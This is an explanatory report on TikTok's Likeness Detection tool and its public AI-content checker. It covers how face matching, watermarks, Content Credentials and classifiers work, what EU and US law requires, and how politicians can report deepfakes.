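This progress makes deepfakes more convincing, but it should also make them easier to find with face matching, because a more exact copy of the minister's face produces a template closer to the minister's own. However, the papers measured how well generators preserve a face, not how well any platform finds the resulting deepfakes. A forger who knows about the tool could also try to evade it by changing the face just enough to lower the score while people still recognise it.

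### Face swaps, cartoons and poor pictures

In a face swap, software replaces an actor's face in an existing video with the minister's. The eyes, nose and mouth imitate the minister, while the hair, ears and outline of the head usually still belong to the actor. The template of the swapped face may fall somewhere between the minister's and the actor's. If the swap is good, it should still score high against the minister's template, since alignment and cropping remove much of the actor's head. If somebody puts another person's face on the minister's body instead, a search for the minister's face will probably find nothing.

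The same software can now make several kinds of imitation. *Stand-In* (2025) presents an add-on for video generators that keeps a person's identity in new videos and can also swap faces and turn footage into other visual styles. It works on cartoon characters even though it was trained only on real people. Ordinary face recognition may work less well on drawings. A face detector trained on photographs can miss a drawn face, and a caricature exaggerates the features that the template depends on. Few viewers would mistake a cartoon for real footage, so missing one matters less for deception, but the person depicted might still object to it.

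Many things unrelated to AI can make a face hard to find. People often post reaction videos that show the original clip in a small corner of the screen. If the minister's face is only 40 pixels wide there, enlarging it doesn't restore the missing detail. Compression blurs fine features each time someone downloads and reposts a clip. Captions, stickers, sunglasses and beauty filters can cover or change parts of the face.

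Turned heads are difficult even for good software, because half of the face is out of view. The miss rates of all the algorithms fell when NIST (2021) removed a group of images from one of its tests. Most of these were profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts, or photographs on the wall behind the intended person. TikTok can't remove such images from uploaded videos, and a campaign video may well contain both a minister in profile and a poster of the minister's rival.

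### The faces of people who have not enrolled

YouTube's system scans the faces of everyone in the videos it searches, including children, because it has to examine a face to determine whether the person has enrolled. It then discards the data of those who haven't. YouTube compares the process to Content ID, its system for finding copyrighted material, which also has to check uploads that contain none.

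YouTube says the tool does not perform facial recognition on everyone, because it has no reference image for a passer-by in the background. But if the tool works in the standard way, it still computes a template of the passer-by's face, even if the template exists only briefly. Whether that counts as facial recognition depends on how the term is defined.

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, runs a comparable system to find scams that use someone's image. *How are we using facial recognition technology to protect you from scams* explains that Meta computes templates, called embeddings, from a person's profile photos. During the search, Meta may "incidentally and temporarily" process other people's images, but it doesn't store that data. TikTok's tool must do something similar, at least with the videos it searches.

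Because YouTube discards strangers' data, people who enrol late may miss earlier deepfakes of themselves. YouTube searches each new video once and keeps no templates of faces that matched nobody. If a politician enrols on Tuesday, a deepfake uploaded on Monday may never appear in the results, although a fresh copy uploaded on Wednesday could. To find the original, YouTube would have to process the old video again. Keeping a template of every face on the platform in case its owner enrolled later would avoid this, but it would be far more intrusive. If TikTok also searches only new uploads, it would have the same gap, which would give politicians another reason to enrol before a campaign.

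### Does the search cover voices?

TikTok has confirmed only that the tool searches for faces. Matt Navarra's post about the July test, which Malik quotes, also describes content that may use a creator's face, and AFP's launch story refers to a person's "image".

YouTube is further along. According to an April 2026 copy of its help page, the tool looks only for faces, but people who enrol already agree to let YouTube process the sound in their videos and may have to provide a voice sample later. In September, YouTube announced that it would add voice detection. *YouTube adds voice to likeness detection as platform expands AI impersonation protections* (Macdonald, 2026) describes the voice check as an additional layer meant to make matches more accurate. In early October, Stout wrote in *Made on YouTube 2026* that detection of speaking voices was due later in the year.

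Voice matching works much like face matching. A neural network turns a stretch of speech into a list of numbers, and the software compares it with a list made from the enrolled person's speech. Checking the voice as well as the face can remove many false matches. If 1 stranger in 100,000 passes the face check and 1 in 100 passes the voice check, only about 1 in 10 million would pass both, provided the two are independent. But a system that required both would miss a deepfake of a minister with an actor's voice. YouTube would do better to use the voice to raise or lower its confidence in a face match.

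On 4 December 2026, YouTube also began to roll out a separate tool that searches for AI-generated content simulating a participating artist's singing voice, according to the company's announcement, *How we're protecting and rewarding artists as AI changes music* (Diab, 2026). A fake song often comes with only a still image, so this tool has to work without a face. It is for artists and their representatives, and wouldn't help a politician whose speaking voice someone has cloned.

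TikTok's face search could find a video that clones an enrolled person's voice only if the video also shows their face. For example, it could find a fake recording of a minister played over the minister's photo. If the recording played over pictures of a polling station instead, there would be no face to match, and the minister's staff would have to find the video themselves.

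## How does TikTok know that a video was made with AI?

TikTok relies on four kinds of evidence: the uploader's own declaration, signed metadata called Content Credentials, invisible watermarks, and classifiers that predict from the pixels or sound whether AI was involved. A forger can skip the declaration, strip the metadata and avoid generators whose watermarks TikTok reads. TikTok must then rely on the classifiers, and it gives no error rates for them in its announcements.

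### Why this matters for the face search

The wording of TikTok's sign-up screens suggests that Likeness Detection compares faces only in videos already identified as AI-generated. If so, it will miss any deepfake that has not been identified as AI-generated.

TikTok has disclosed which signals it uses to label AI videos, but not whether Likeness Detection uses the same ones or whether a video needs an AI label before the search includes it. Applying those signals to Likeness Detection is therefore only an inference. TikTok could reasonably use a looser test for the face search than for labels, because comparing a few genuine videos by mistake does little harm, while publicly mislabeling one would annoy its creator.

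### The uploader's declaration

TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated content and gives them a tool to do so. It also automatically labels anything made with its own AI effects.

Declarations work well for creators who don't mean to deceive, such as someone who uses AI to appear as a Roman emperor. They need no detection software, and they cover videos from generators that leave no other trace. But someone who wants viewers to believe a fake speech is real won't declare it. Penalties for unlabelled content may deter creators with an audience to lose, but they are unlikely to deter someone using a new, anonymous account.

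Users can also falsely declare that a real video was made with AI. For example, a candidate's supporter could repost a genuine, embarrassing clip with an AI label so that viewers dismiss it.

### Content Credentials

Content Credentials follow a standard from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group. When a generator that supports the standard finishes a video, it writes a short record of which software made the file and whether AI was involved. It also computes a hash, a short string of characters that would be different if anyone altered the video. The generator then signs both with a secret key belonging to the company that runs it.

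When someone uploads the file, TikTok can compute the hash again and compare it with the signed one. It can also check the signature with the company's public key, which a certificate ties to the company's name. If both checks succeed, the record comes from that company and belongs to this video, and TikTok adds an AI label.

The signature makes a record hard to forge but doesn't stop people from deleting it. The record is stored in the file alongside the picture and sound, so a program that saves a new copy may leave it out, and a screen recording always does. TikTok acknowledged in November 2025 that such labels may disappear when people edit or reupload content elsewhere. A missing record is weak evidence for or against a video being AI-made, because most genuine videos have none.

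The generator also has to write its record in a form that TikTok reads. IPTC (2026), the standards body for the news industry, reported that Instagram recognised some Meta AI images as AI-made, but TikTok, LinkedIn and YouTube did not. Meta had marked them with a different kind of metadata, a field that IPTC maintains. Indicator, a publication that investigates online deception, pointed out in March 2026 that Meta nevertheless sits on C2PA's steering committee.

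TikTok joined the same committee in July 2026, according to C2PA (2026). ChannelX's *TikTok expands AI literacy initiatives and joins C2PA Steering Committee* (2026), which reproduces most of TikTok's announcement, says TikTok had become the first video platform to implement Content Credentials two years earlier. TikTok has also been working on attaching these credentials to content made on the platform, so that other companies can recognise a video after somebody downloads it.

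### Invisible watermarks and VeraDura

A watermark is part of the picture or sound itself, so it can survive the loss of all metadata. In a simplified example, software picks 10,000 pixels in a frame and, following a secret pattern, makes half of them one step brighter and the other half one step darker. Brightness usually runs from 0 to 255, so nobody would notice a one-step change.

To check a frame, the detector adds up the brightness of the pixels that should be brighter and subtracts the brightness of those that should be darker. In an unmarked frame, the two sums roughly cancel out. If the pixels vary independently in brightness with a standard deviation of 20, the difference has a standard deviation of 20 × √10,000 = 2,000. In a marked frame, the difference is about 10,000, or five standard deviations. A difference at least that large would occur by chance in about one unmarked frame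 in 3.5 million.

If someone crops away three-quarters of the frame, only 2,500 marked pixels remain, so the difference falls to 2,500 while its standard deviation falls to 1,000. About one unmarked frame in 160 would score that high by chance, which is too many for a reliable label. The detector also has to work out where the remaining pixels were in the original frame. Combining many frames restores some reliability, and modern watermarks use more elaborate patterns, but heavy editing still weakens them.

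Other companies' watermarks have failed in this way. The EBU found that Google's detector for its SynthID watermark missed an AI-generated image after someone photographed it on a screen. It also cites a July 2026 Reuters analysis in which Meta's detector failed to identify some of Meta's own images after they were cropped.

In November 2025 TikTok said it would start adding a watermark "that only we can read" to content made with its own tools, such as AI Editor Pro, and to content uploaded with Content Credentials. If someone downloads such a video, strips the metadata and posts it again, TikTok can still recognise it.

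By November 2026 TikTok was calling its watermark VeraDura, presumably the 2025 watermark or a successor. According to *TikTok lanza un detector de vídeos creados con su propia IA* (Elia, 2026), TikTok developed it to hold up better when people download, edit and share content on other networks. IT之家 calls it harder to remove, but neither source gives a test result.

VeraDura can't identify a new deepfake from another company's generator if the file arrives without Content Credentials, because the file doesn't contain the watermark yet. It might contain a different watermark, such as Meta's Content Seal or Google's SynthID, which OpenAI adopted in 2026. TikTok's descriptions of its labelling mention only its own watermark. If TikTok could also read SynthID, it would have a way to recognise output from two of the largest AI companies after the metadata has been removed.

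### Classifiers

A classifier can detect AI-generated videos even when neither the uploader nor the generator has labeled them. Developers train it on large numbers of real and AI-generated videos until it can tell them apart, and it then estimates how likely each new video is to be AI-generated. TikTok says it uses its own detection models but doesn't describe them.

A system from the chipmaker Nvidia gives some idea of how these classifiers work. According to the EBU, it looks for statistical traces that are common in AI-generated video, including patterns in how finely the picture varies from point to point. It scores each frame and gives an overall probability that the video is synthetic. The EBU had mixed results with the demo version. Audio classifiers look for similar traces in voice recordings.

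A new generator may leave traces that were not in the training videos, and compression can blur traces the detector has learned. Partial fakes are also hard to detect. If a forger replaces the voice in a video of a genuine speech and alters only the mouth, nearly all the pixels still come from a camera.

The risk of wrong labels limits how sensitive TikTok can make a classifier. If the classifier checked 10 million genuine videos and wrongly flagged 1% of them, 100,000 videos would be mislabeled as AI-made. A stricter threshold would reduce these errors, but as with face matching, the classifier would then miss more fakes.

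It is unclear how much TikTok's labels depend on classifiers. TikTok's July 2026 announcement, as ChannelX reproduces it, credits Content Credentials, creators' own labels and the invisible watermark, but doesn't mention classifiers. The list may be incomplete, since the announcement was partly about joining C2PA.

### Following one deepfake through the checks

Suppose someone uses another company's generator to make a 20-second video of a regional minister resigning. The generator attaches Content Credentials and hides its company's watermark in the picture. The forger uses an editing program to add a caption styled like a news channel's, exports a new file and posts it on TikTok without declaring that it is AI-generated.

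- **Declaration:** There is none.
- **Content Credentials:** The editing program didn't copy them into the new file, so TikTok finds nothing to read.
- **Watermark:** The generator's watermark may have survived the export, but TikTok would need that company's detector to find it. VeraDura is absent because the video didn't come from a ByteDance tool and had no Content Credentials when it arrived.
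- **Classifier:** This is the only check left, and it has to judge a file that the export has compressed again.

If the classifier's score is high enough, TikTok can treat the video as AI-generated and compare the face in it with the minister's. If the score is too low and the search covers only identified AI content, the minister gets no match, even after enrolling months earlier. TikTok must then rely on other methods, such as user reports and fact-checkers' alerts.

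If the forger had posted the original file, TikTok could have read the Content Credentials, labelled the video and added its own watermark to help it recognise later copies. A forger could avoid that risk by running a freely downloadable generator that adds no marks.

### The public checking tool

The public web page that TikTok presented in London is called Identify AI-Generated Content. It is free and needs no TikTok account. It covers TikTok's own AI tools and four ByteDance apps, which Kitson names as CapCut, Dreamina, Hypic and Pippit.

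The page accepts images up to 20 MB and video or audio files up to 100 MB. Elia lists JPG, PNG, WebP, MP4, MOV and MP3 among the formats. A sharp phone video might run at 10 megabits per second, which would reach 100 MB in 80 seconds. Someone with a longer video could cut it or compress it further, though compression may weaken the watermark. According to Kitson, TikTok says it deletes files immediately after the check and doesn't use them to train AI.

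The tool reads two signals, Content Credentials and VeraDura, so it can't recognise a video from Google's or OpenAI's generators as AI-generated unless a ByteDance tool has also marked it. Even ByteDance's own output can go undetected. The EBU quotes TikTok as explaining that "no AI detection tool is 100% foolproof", because the metadata may be missing, the watermark may have degraded, or the content may be older than both.

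A press officer who receives a suspicious clip on WhatsApp could try the page first. A positive result is good evidence that somebody used a ByteDance AI tool, though perhaps only to edit real footage. The officer can conclude very little from a negative result, so telling journalists that the clip had "passed" TikTok's check would be a mistake.

A public detector can also help forgers remove the watermark, because they can upload a marked video, alter it slightly and try again until the tool no longer finds it. TikTok argued in 2025 that a watermark only it could read would be harder to remove, but the page now gives everyone at least a yes or no answer. TikTok could limit repeated checks, but the launch reports don't mention whether it does.

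The page is separate from Likeness Detection, and Hutchinson reports them as two announcements. Users don't need to enrol, and the page checks one file that they already have, wherever it came from. It does not look for anyone's face, search TikTok for copies or report the video to moderators.

### How often TikTok labels AI videos

Independent tests suggest that TikTok fails to label many AI-generated videos. For an audit published in October 2025, Indicator made 516 posts containing AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms labelled 169 of them, or 33%. TikTok labelled content from its own in-app tool but none of the other AI videos. TikTok didn't dispute the findings.

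The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools. TikTok labelled about a third of what Indicator posted there, which was an improvement. LinkedIn and Pinterest each labelled 67% and YouTube roughly half, while Instagram labelled only 15 of 105 images. The results depended on how the content was made and which device Indicator used to upload it.

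The one-third figure can't be applied to TikTok as a whole, because the test files came from three companies and didn't reflect the mix of AI videos that people post, many of which creators label themselves. The rate could well be lower for deliberate deepfakes, since forgers have more reason to remove the marks. TikTok may also have improved since March.

The audits counted only labels that viewers can see. Andy Parsons of Adobe, a leading figure in C2PA, told Indicator that platforms sometimes read Content Credentials for internal purposes without showing the result to users. If TikTok does this, Likeness Detection could search some AI videos that have no label.

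TikTok says it had labelled 1.3 billion videos as AI-generated by November 2025, over 3 billion by July 2026 and over 5 billion by November 2026. Libertad Digital describes the 5 billion as videos that users made with TikTok's own filters and generative features, but IT之家 and Elia describe them as AI-generated videos that TikTok has labelled, which fits the earlier figures better.

A count of labelled videos can't show how many were missed. The share that TikTok labels is:

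share labelled = L / (L + M)

TikTok has announced that 5 billion AI videos have a label, but not how many lack one. Those labels would cover 83% of AI videos if TikTok had missed 1 billion, but only 33% if it had missed 10 billion. The rapid growth in labelled videos doesn't show whether TikTok is catching a larger share, because the total would rise if TikTok got better at labelling or if people posted more AI videos.

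TikTok could estimate M by having experts examine a random sample of unlabelled uploads. The overall rate might be good even if results for political deepfakes were poor, because billions of openly labelled cartoons and special effects would outweigh a few thousand forged speeches.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act sets transparency rules that began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers, the companies that develop AI systems, must add a machine-readable mark to the images, video, sound and text their systems produce. The European Commission says the marking must be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as is technically feasible. Deployers, who use such systems professionally, must disclose deepfakes and some AI-written text on matters of public interest.

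A campaign office that publishes a deepfake of an opponent is therefore a deployer and must disclose that it is a deepfake. If the work is obviously satirical, a more discreet notice is enough. The rule doesn't cover a private individual who makes a deepfake for fun, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes personal, non-professional use.

An amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 but did not change the substance of the transparency duties, as Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains. Generators already on the market before 2 August had a transition period until 2 December 2026 to start marking their output. According to ComplianceHub.Wiki, newer systems had to do so from the first day, and deployers got no extra time to start disclosing deepfakes.

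Kitson wrote that TikTok's new tools align with the Act, but the Act did not require Likeness Detection. Article 50 does not require anyone to search for a person's face, and it does not require platforms to label what other people upload. TikTok and ByteDance have duties under it mainly because they also make AI generators, and their watermarks and Content Credentials are an obvious way to meet those duties.

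The link to the public checking tool is more plausible, though still indirect. The EU has a voluntary code of practice that gives companies an agreed way to comply with Article 50. Providers that sign its first section commit to offering a detector, as Indicator reported in August 2026. The European Commission (2026) listed 103 signatories of that section on 18 November, the day before TikTok's event. Google, Meta and OpenAI were among them, but TikTok and ByteDance were not. TikTok and ByteDance can comply by other means but will have to show that those means are adequate, and a public detector might help them do so.

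California's AI Transparency Act may have given TikTok a stronger reason. It took effect on the same day as Article 50 and directly requires AI providers with at least 1 million users to offer a public detector. Soon afterwards, Indicator and the human rights organisation WITNESS examined thirteen companies, including TikTok. Seven appeared to have no dedicated public detector, and only one of the other six had a detector that recognised every test image from the company's own generator.

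Article 50 could still help Likeness Detection indirectly. If more generators mark their output in ways that TikTok can read, TikTok will identify more deepfakes as AI-generated when they are uploaded and can then run the face search on them. This will help least against forgers who choose a generator that doesn't mark its output or who know how to remove the marks.

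## What can an enrolled person do with a flagged video?

An enrolled person can review each match and report it to TikTok or leave it alone. They can't delete the video, and TikTok has not said that it hides a video while it considers a report. Most of what outsiders know about the tool's screens comes from the US test in July 2026. If the tool misses a fake, or the person shown can't enrol, that person has to use TikTok's ordinary reporting forms or a legal route.

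### What the person sees

The sign-up screens in the US test mentioned two kinds of match, posts and accounts. According to Net Influencer, creators could use the tool to review both and report any that used their image without permission.

The November reports describe much the same process. Закон і Бізнес wrote that the system sends a notification each time it finds a suspicious clip or profile. This fits the dashboard Phelippeaux described, since a notification could open the list. Neither report says whether the notifications arrive in the app or by email, or whether the person can limit them, as someone with dozens of matches a day would probably want to do.

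None of these reports lists what the dashboard shows for each match. The uploader's name, the date, the number of views and any AI label would help someone judge a match quickly. It is also unclear what makes a whole account a match. Perhaps the account has an AI-generated profile picture or has posted several matching videos. An impostor who uses only genuine photos and reposted clips might not appear, because the test screens described a search for AI-generated content.

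The reports confirm only that an enrolled person can report a match or do nothing. YouTube's tool also lets people archive a match they have dealt with. TikTok's may too, but the reports don't mention it.

### What a report does

An enrolled person can report a video or account for TikTok to examine. Neither TikTok's press release, as IT之家 summarises it, nor CP24's AFP story includes a promise to remove what is reported. If the person doesn't report a match, it stays on TikTok unless one of the platform's other checks catches it.

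A reported video probably stays visible until TikTok decides. None of the launch reports mentions hiding it or excluding it from recommendations in the meantime. If a fake is gaining 20,000 views an hour, a one-day wait adds 480,000 views.

Coverage of the test differs on what the person reports. Net Influencer describes unauthorised use of a creator's image. Sobotka (2026), in *TikTok chce chránit tvůrce a testuje ochranu proti AI kopiím tváře*, a Czech article based on The Verge's reporting, describes misuse of identity. KOCPC's *Following YouTube, TikTok also began testing its own AI portrait recognition tool* describes a video or account impersonating the creator. These can be different complaints. For example, an account called "Quick Profit Tips" that posts a deepfake of a minister selling shares uses the minister's face without pretending to be the minister's account.

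The category chosen for a report may affect how the platform handles it. On many platforms, a computer handles the first report, and a report of impersonation triggers a different algorithm from a report of abuse, according to the Revenge Porn Helpline's *Reporting to social media platforms*. The helpline was writing about platforms in general, and nobody has published the categories in TikTok's tool. If the tool offers a choice, the person should read the options before picking one.

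**Staff.** TikTok hasn't said whether an aide can send reports for a politician, as a channel's managers and editors can on YouTube.

The sources don't mention a way to report several matches at once. Reporting 48 matches at two minutes each would take more than an hour and a half. If one account posted most of the fakes, reporting the account might be quicker, though it is unclear whether TikTok would then check all of that account's videos.

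Reporting every flagged video without watching it first would be a mistake. Under Article 23 of the EU's Digital Services Act, platforms must, after a warning, temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently sends manifestly unfounded ones. The rule covers formal notices of illegal content, but careless reports could also make TikTok's reviewers trust the sender less.

It is also unclear whether the tool notifies people of TikTok's decision. For ordinary account reports, EBRAND, a brand protection company, says on its blog that users may get a notification in the app.

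EU law gives a firmer guarantee to people who report content as illegal. Under Article 16 of the Digital Services Act, the platform must confirm that it received the notice if the sender gave contact details. It must then tell the sender without undue delay what it decided, whether it used automated means, and how to challenge the decision. A report made through Likeness Detection might not count as a notice under Article 16, because it might allege only a breach of TikTok's own rules. Since 2023, TikTok has had a separate option for reporting illegal content in the EU, which a European politician could also use if they think a fake breaks the law.

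### A candidate with five matches

Suppose the tool works as it did in the US test, and a parliamentary candidate opens the dashboard three weeks before polling day and finds five matches. Only two clearly warrant a report.

In a **scam endorsement**, the candidate appears to urge viewers to put their savings into a cryptocurrency scheme. This video is easy to report because the candidate never said the words or agreed to the video. Hany Farid, who studies digital forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, said in Michigan Public's story that people's identities are used "all the time" to sell crypto scams or bogus cures, and that the victim is usually famous or an influencer.

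Before reporting the video, the candidate should save the link, the account name and a screen recording. TikTok or the scammer may take the video down, and the police or a financial regulator may want to see it. The candidate can also post their own warning while the fake is still up.

Scammers often upload the same clip from several accounts. In 2024 TikTok said that when it identifies misleading video or audio that is spreading elsewhere online and breaks its rules, it tries to catch similar versions automatically. The candidate should still watch for copies and report them.

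**An impersonating account** might use the candidate's name with one letter changed and an AI-generated portrait, and ask followers for donations. If the candidate reports only one video, the account may keep posting, so reporting the account itself makes more sense. Report Harmful Content, a British reporting service, says that when TikTok receives an impersonation report, it asks the account holder to revise the profile or may ban the account. Enrolment should help because the candidate has already proved who they are, but TikTok hasn't said whether its reviewers can see that.

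A comedy account posts a video of the candidate rapping about potholes, with an AI label and a caption calling it a parody. The candidate didn't consent and could report it, but few viewers will be fooled, and complaining can bring the video a much larger audience. Leaving it alone is probably wiser. If somebody reposts the clip without the caption and presents it as real, the candidate can report the repost.

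A rival has posted part of a real television interview in which the candidate stumbled over a question about taxes. The clip isn't a deepfake. YouTube's help page says that people can't have genuine footage removed under its privacy policies, but can file a copyright request if someone has used their video without authorisation. They must first consider exceptions such as fair use. TikTok also accepts copyright complaints, but the broadcaster probably owns the rights to this interview, so the candidate would have no claim. If someone had used AI to change an answer, the candidate should report the clip and keep a link to the original broadcast for comparison.

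The last match shows a lookalike, a bus driver from another city who adds AI-generated backgrounds to his videos. Reporting the video would send a harmless post to TikTok's reviewers. The candidate should leave it alone, or mark it as a mistake if the tool has a button for that.

### Reporting a fake that the tool missed

Anyone can report a TikTok video without enrolling. In the app, they press and hold on the video, tap "Report" and choose a reason. A press officer who can't open the candidate's dashboard can still do this. This is also how to report a cloned voice in a video that doesn't show the person's face.

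The British online safety charity SWGfL's *the professionals online safety helpline and tiktok* explains how to report a fake account through TikTok's web form. The person chooses "Report a potential violation", then "Account violation", then "Impersonation", though TikTok may have changed these menus since. The web form also suits an official who doesn't have the app. TikTok has a separate privacy form for people who object to how a post uses their personal information.

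SWGfL's helpline passes some kinds of complaint to TikTok for teachers and other professionals, but generally not complaints about impersonation. It can't prove that an account is fake, and it says TikTok's specialist team needs to receive these reports directly. A politician's office will therefore probably have to make the case itself, with evidence such as a link to the real account or an official web page.

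Ordinary reports don't always lead to action. AI-generated characters on other accounts had recited the words of a creator named Palmer. She told Michigan Public in 2025 that she had reported every kind of copying to TikTok and that nothing had happened. This is one person's experience, and it predates Likeness Detection.

### Political contacts and trusted flaggers

The launch reports include no dedicated contact for politicians and no evidence that TikTok handles their cases faster. TikTok does employ people to deal with governments and parties, including Francesca Scapolo, who spoke at the London launch. A campaign could ask them well before polling day how to raise an urgent case.

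An enrolled person can also contact fact-checkers, some of whom TikTok already pays to verify videos. Before recent European elections, signatories of the EU's code on disinformation have also run a rapid response system, which fact-checkers and civil society groups use to alert platforms to urgent cases. A campaign can't send alerts through it directly, but it can take its evidence to an organisation that can.

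The Digital Services Act also creates "trusted flaggers", organisations whose notices platforms must handle first, though the platform still decides what to do about each notice. Under Article 22, a national regulator gives this status to organisations that have shown expertise in finding illegal content and are independent of the platforms.

A politician can't become a trusted flagger, so they would have to persuade an existing one to report the video. One that specialises in financial fraud might agree to report the cryptocurrency video. But trusted flaggers' reports get priority only for illegal content. A fake of a candidate announcing their withdrawal could break election, defamation or image-rights law in one country and be legal in another.

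### Intimate images and the Take It Down Act

The United States has a much stricter rule for sexual deepfakes. The Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025, makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images of people without their consent, including realistic ones made with AI. Since 19 May 2026, platforms that host users' posts must also take down such an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove any identical copies they know of. The Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, enforces these removal requirements.

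A valid request has to be in writing. It must include:

- a physical or electronic signature
- enough information for the platform to find the image
- a short statement that the person believes in good faith that they did not consent to its publication
- contact details.

An authorised representative can send the request, so a politician could leave it to a lawyer or an aide. A report through Likeness Detection might lack some of these details, and then the 48 hours might never start. It is safer to use the removal process that the Act requires TikTok to provide and explain clearly.

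The Act covers only images that show nudity or sexual conduct, as the law defines them. It would not help the candidate with the cryptocurrency video or the fake account. It also would not cover a fake of the candidate taking a bribe, which could damage a campaign more than either.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation, an American digital rights group, opposed the removal rule, arguing that such a short deadline would push platforms to delete lawful images without checking them. US copyright law lets an uploader file a counter-notice to get a video restored, but the Take It Down Act has no equivalent.

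People outside the United States can use StopNCII.org, a free service that SWGfL runs for adults. Software on the person's device computes a hash of the intimate image, and participating platforms, including TikTok, check uploads against it. The image never leaves the device. The person needs a copy of the fake, and the hash won't find a new fake made from a different picture.

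## How does TikTok decide whether to remove a reported video?

TikTok removes a reported video if it breaks the Community Guidelines. An AI likeness of a private person breaks them if that person did not consent. An AI likeness of a public figure made without consent breaks them only if the video also does something the guidelines ban, such as misleading viewers about what the person said or endorsed. Software handles the clearest cases and moderators handle the rest.

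### Which version of the rules applies

TikTok's US joint venture attached the full guidelines, in the version that took effect on 13 September 2025, to the moderation report it filed in April, TikTok's *California AB 587 Social Media Companies Terms of Service Report* (2026). The change log *Community Guidelines* (2026) records TikTok's notice that a new version would replace them on 24 September 2026, eight weeks before the London launch.

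TikTok still bans AI-generated content that misleads about matters of public importance or "that harms individuals". ConductAtlas' *AI-Generated Content Labeling Requirement* shows that this one-line summary of the rule was unchanged in a copy from 25 September 2026. The detailed lists under the summary date from 2025 and may have changed, so the current ones are worth checking in borderline cases.

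### Why lack of consent is not enough for a public figure

The 2025 guidelines ban AI content that uses "the likeness of private figures without consent". They have no such line for public figures, whom TikTok defines as adults with a significant public role, such as politicians, officials, business leaders and celebrities. For them, the main ban is on content that misleads people about a matter of public importance. TikTok's examples include videos that falsely show a public figure:

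- being degraded or harassed, or linked to criminal behaviour
- taking a political stance, supporting a product or commenting on a public issue they haven't addressed
- making a political endorsement or condemnation.

TikTok also bans sexualised depictions and AI likenesses made to bully or harass, whoever they show.

An AI video of a finance minister doing a TikTok dance could stay up even if the minister objects, because TikTok's guidelines list dances as a kind of humour they allow. If the video also shows the minister announcing an invented tax rise, TikTok should remove it, even if it has an AI label.

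TikTok's tool can do much less than people would expect from how it is described. Kitson and AFP describe it as a way to find AI content that uses someone's likeness without permission, so a politician could easily conclude that TikTok will take down whatever they didn't approve. YouTube was more explicit when it opened its own tool to officials and journalists, warning that detection "does not guarantee removal".

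Consent might still matter for a public figure. Under its privacy rule, TikTok treats a person's image or voice as personal information and may remove it if sharing it is likely to cause emotional distress. The rule isn't limited to private people, but TikTok generally wants more context before acting. Its US terms of service also forbid uploads that break laws requiring the consent of the people shown. A politician in a place with such a law could make a legal complaint even if the video misleads nobody.

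### Private people and under-18s

TikTok counts everyone under 18 as a private figure, however famous, along with adults who have no significant public role. It gives no follower count at which a creator becomes a public figure. A cookery creator with 40,000 followers might still be a private figure, and would then have a stronger case than a prime minister for getting the same harmless video removed. Creators who report a match should say that they didn't consent, if the form lets them.

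TikTok's *Integrity and Authenticity* (2023) already gave AI videos of public figures "more latitude" than those of private people, and TikTok (2024) kept the distinction in different words.

| Version | AI likeness of an under-18 | AI likeness of a private adult | AI likeness of a public figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Banned | Banned | Banned in political or commercial endorsements, or if it broke another rule |
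| April 2024 | Banned | Banned without permission | Banned in certain false contexts, such as being bullied or making an endorsement |
| September 2025 | Banned without consent | Banned without consent | Banned if it misleads on a matter of public importance, or breaks another rule |

As written, the rule for minors has become looser. The 2024 text banned any AI likeness of a young person, while the 2025 text bans those made without consent and doesn't specify whether the child or a parent must consent. There is no consent exception to the bans on sexual content involving minors, including AI-generated images, or on accounts devoted to AI images of young people in sexualised poses or clothing suited to adults.

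If TikTok limits the tool to adults, as YouTube does with its own, a 16-year-old creator would have a stronger right to removal than a politician but would have to find any deepfakes without the tool.

### Rules that reach further than the face search

TikTok's definition of a likeness includes the voice, body and gestures, so a minister can report a cloned voice under the AI rule even though the tool searches only for faces. The same rule covers heavy editing without AI, such as cutting a sentence to change its meaning or changing a clip's speed. Slowing down a real speech to make the minister sound drunk could break the rule, but a search for AI-generated content might never find the video.

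TikTok also bans accounts that impersonate someone, unless the display name identifies them as fan or parody accounts. The 2023 guidelines distinguished the display name from the @username, so an account called @pm_parody that displays the prime minister's real name would not qualify for the exception.

The misinformation rules ban false claims about how to vote, who can run for office and who won an election, even if the person posting them didn't mean to deceive anyone. The fraud rules ban fake investment offers and posing as a celebrity to sell something.

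TikTok's harassment rules protect public figures less than private people. According to an earlier copy of the guidelines kept by ConductAtlas, TikTok allows critical commentary about political figures but removes content that "crosses into severe harm". Such content includes threats, sexual harassment and the malicious publication of a home address.

### Who reviews a report

TikTok's software checks the images, sound, title, description and keywords of every video before it goes up. If the software identifies a violation with high confidence, it removes the video automatically, mostly in clear-cut cases such as nudity. It sends less certain cases to moderators and lets the rest through. In 2024, more than 96% of the content TikTok removed automatically came down before anyone viewed it. A deepfake that an enrolled person finds on the platform has usually passed this check already.

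A report can prompt another review, in which TikTok again uses software for clear-cut violations and people for new or complex ones. Reports from the tool presumably follow the same route, but TikTok's filing covers the second half of 2025, before Likeness Detection existed. TikTok can also send a video to a moderator because it has many views, so a viral fake may get a human review even if nobody reports it.

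Some moderators specialise in misinformation. They have extra training, a database of fact-checked claims, and direct access to fact-checkers. TikTok also uses large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to pick out the factual claims in a video. For example, the software might extract "the minister resigned on Tuesday" from a three-minute clip about a government crisis so that a moderator can check it.

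The fact-checkers work for independent organisations accredited by the International Fact-Checking Network. They assess whether a claim is accurate, and TikTok considers their assessment when deciding what to do. They can help establish that a speech never took place, but they can't help judge whether a parody is obvious enough.

TikTok's *Combating harmful misinformation* treats undermining trust in elections as a societal harm, so a finding that a concession speech is fake should count more toward removal than a finding that a restaurant review is fake.

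While fact-checkers examine a video, TikTok keeps it out of the For You feed, the stream of recommended videos where users find much of what they watch. It also keeps out realistic, potentially misleading videos about public matters that it hasn't yet confirmed are AI-generated or edited. This could slow a deepfake's spread considerably, though people could still find it through search or on the uploader's profile. TikTok hasn't said that a report from an enrolled person automatically puts a video in either category.

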